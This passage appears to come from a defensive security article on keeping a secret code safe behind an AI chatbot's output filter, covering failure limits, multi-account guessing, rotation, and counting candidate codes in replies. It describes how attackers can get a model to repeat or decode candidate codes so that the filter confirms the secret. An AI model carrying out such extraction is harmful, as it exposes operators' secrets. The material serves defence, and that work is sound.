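- The service must check the entire password, which prevents an attacker from confirming it in pieces.
- For codes that a service sends to a user's device, a limit on failures is compulsory if the code has less than 64 bits of randomness. A random code of 11 letters and digits has about 65 bits, while the six-character codes in the SaTML contest had only about 36.
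- Sending a new code must not reset the count of failures. Otherwise, an attacker could request a fresh six-digit code after every 100 attempts. After 10,000 codes, she would have had a 63% chance of guessing at least one.

A strict limit can also let an attacker lock someone else out by entering wrong codes on purpose. NIST allows services to add measures against this. A shop could accept codes only from customers who have already logged in, so an attacker who can't access someone else's account could use up only her own attempts.

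### Attackers with many accounts

Per-account limits do little to protect a code that every account shares. An attacker with 10,000 accounts could make 100 checks from each, or a million in total. OWASP's 2026 edition advises limiting how many requests a single source can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but an attacker can get around this limit by using many sources.

Giving each customer a different code, valid only in that customer's account, largely solves this problem. An attacker who opens new accounts learns nothing about other customers' codes.

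An attacker could still spread her guesses over many accounts if she didn't mind whose she got into. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* analysed almost 70 million Yahoo passwords. About 1% could be guessed within ten attempts, according to *Online passwords are insecure (2012)*, a news report on the study. At that rate, ten guesses on each of 100,000 accounts would open about 1,000 of them. If each account had its own random six-digit code instead, the same million guesses would open about one.

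Looking for patterns across accounts can expose an attacker who spreads guesses among them. Tian, Herley and Schechter (2018) found that many services count only failed attempts. They proposed heavier penalties for trying passwords that attackers often guess, and lower limits for accounts with weak passwords. A chatbot operator could similarly investigate when many accounts submit the same wrong code.

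An operator could also cap the total number of checks across all accounts. If *N* values are equally likely and the operator accepts a probability *p* that someone will find the secret, the cap is

*n* = *pN*.

If the operator accepts a one in 1,000 risk of a correct guess, a shared six-digit code allows 1,000 checks over its lifetime. Honest customers' typing mistakes could use these up, and an attacker could exhaust them deliberately to block everyone. Lengthening the code is usually the better solution, because a random 16-character code would raise the cap to 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which the operator wouldn't need to enforce.

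### Changing the secret in time

Replacing a secret regularly, known as rotation, makes an attacker's fragments and lists of candidates useless. It helps much less against random guessing. If a four-digit PIN changed after every 100 checks, an attacker who made 10,000 checks would still find a current PIN with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%.

Rotation protects a confirmed code only if the code changes before the attacker uses it. Suppose the code changes every *R* minutes, and she confirms it at a random point in that period and uses it *d* minutes later. Rotation stops her with probability *d*/*R*, capped at 1. If the code changes once a day and she uses it after one minute, rotation stops her only 0.07% of the time. If it changes every ten minutes, rotation stops her 10% of the time. Ten-minute rotation would always stop her if she needed an hour to use the code, for instance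 because she had to travel to a locked door.

The operator can do better by changing the code as soon as the filter finds it in a reply, before the user sees any response. Even a visible refusal would then confirm only a code that no longer works. This suits codes that honest users never type, because any customer who quoted the code would cancel it.

NIST forbids services from making people change their passwords periodically, but requires a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. Random codes that nobody has to memorise are easier to replace, so an operator can change them both on a schedule and after a guess matches. An operator usually can't replace a business rule this way, because the business still needs the same rule.

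### Guesses that look like ordinary chat

A login page can count wrong guesses because everything people type into the password box is an attempt, but a filter that looks for a secret registers only the right guess. If a user asks the model to copy a wrong code, the exchange looks like any other request to repeat text. An operator who counts only failed logins could therefore record none while an attacker checks thousands of codes in the chat.

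Limiting messages doesn't solve this either, because one reply can contain hundreds of candidates. The operator can instead count each string in a reply as an attempt if it has the same format as the secret. If the secret is a six-character code, a reply with 200 such codes would use up 200 attempts. Counting in the reply also catches candidates that the user disguised and the model decoded.

Order numbers and other harmless strings may have the same format as the secret and use up an honest customer's allowance of guesses. A distinctive format makes this less likely. For example, every secret could be "ZQ-" followed by 16 random characters. An attacker who learned the prefix would still have to guess all 16 characters.

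The service must apply the limit in the same way whether or not one of the strings is the secret, or the limit will confirm a guess. It must also apply the limit before showing any of the reply. If it displayed 200 candidates and then blocked the next message, the attacker would already have her answer.

This method can't count guesses at short fragments, because three-character strings appear in almost any text. A service that reacts to fragments needs a different response or a different model. The operator also has to combine the counts from every place where someone can test the same secret. If the website, phone app and developer interface each allow 100 checks, an attacker can make 300.
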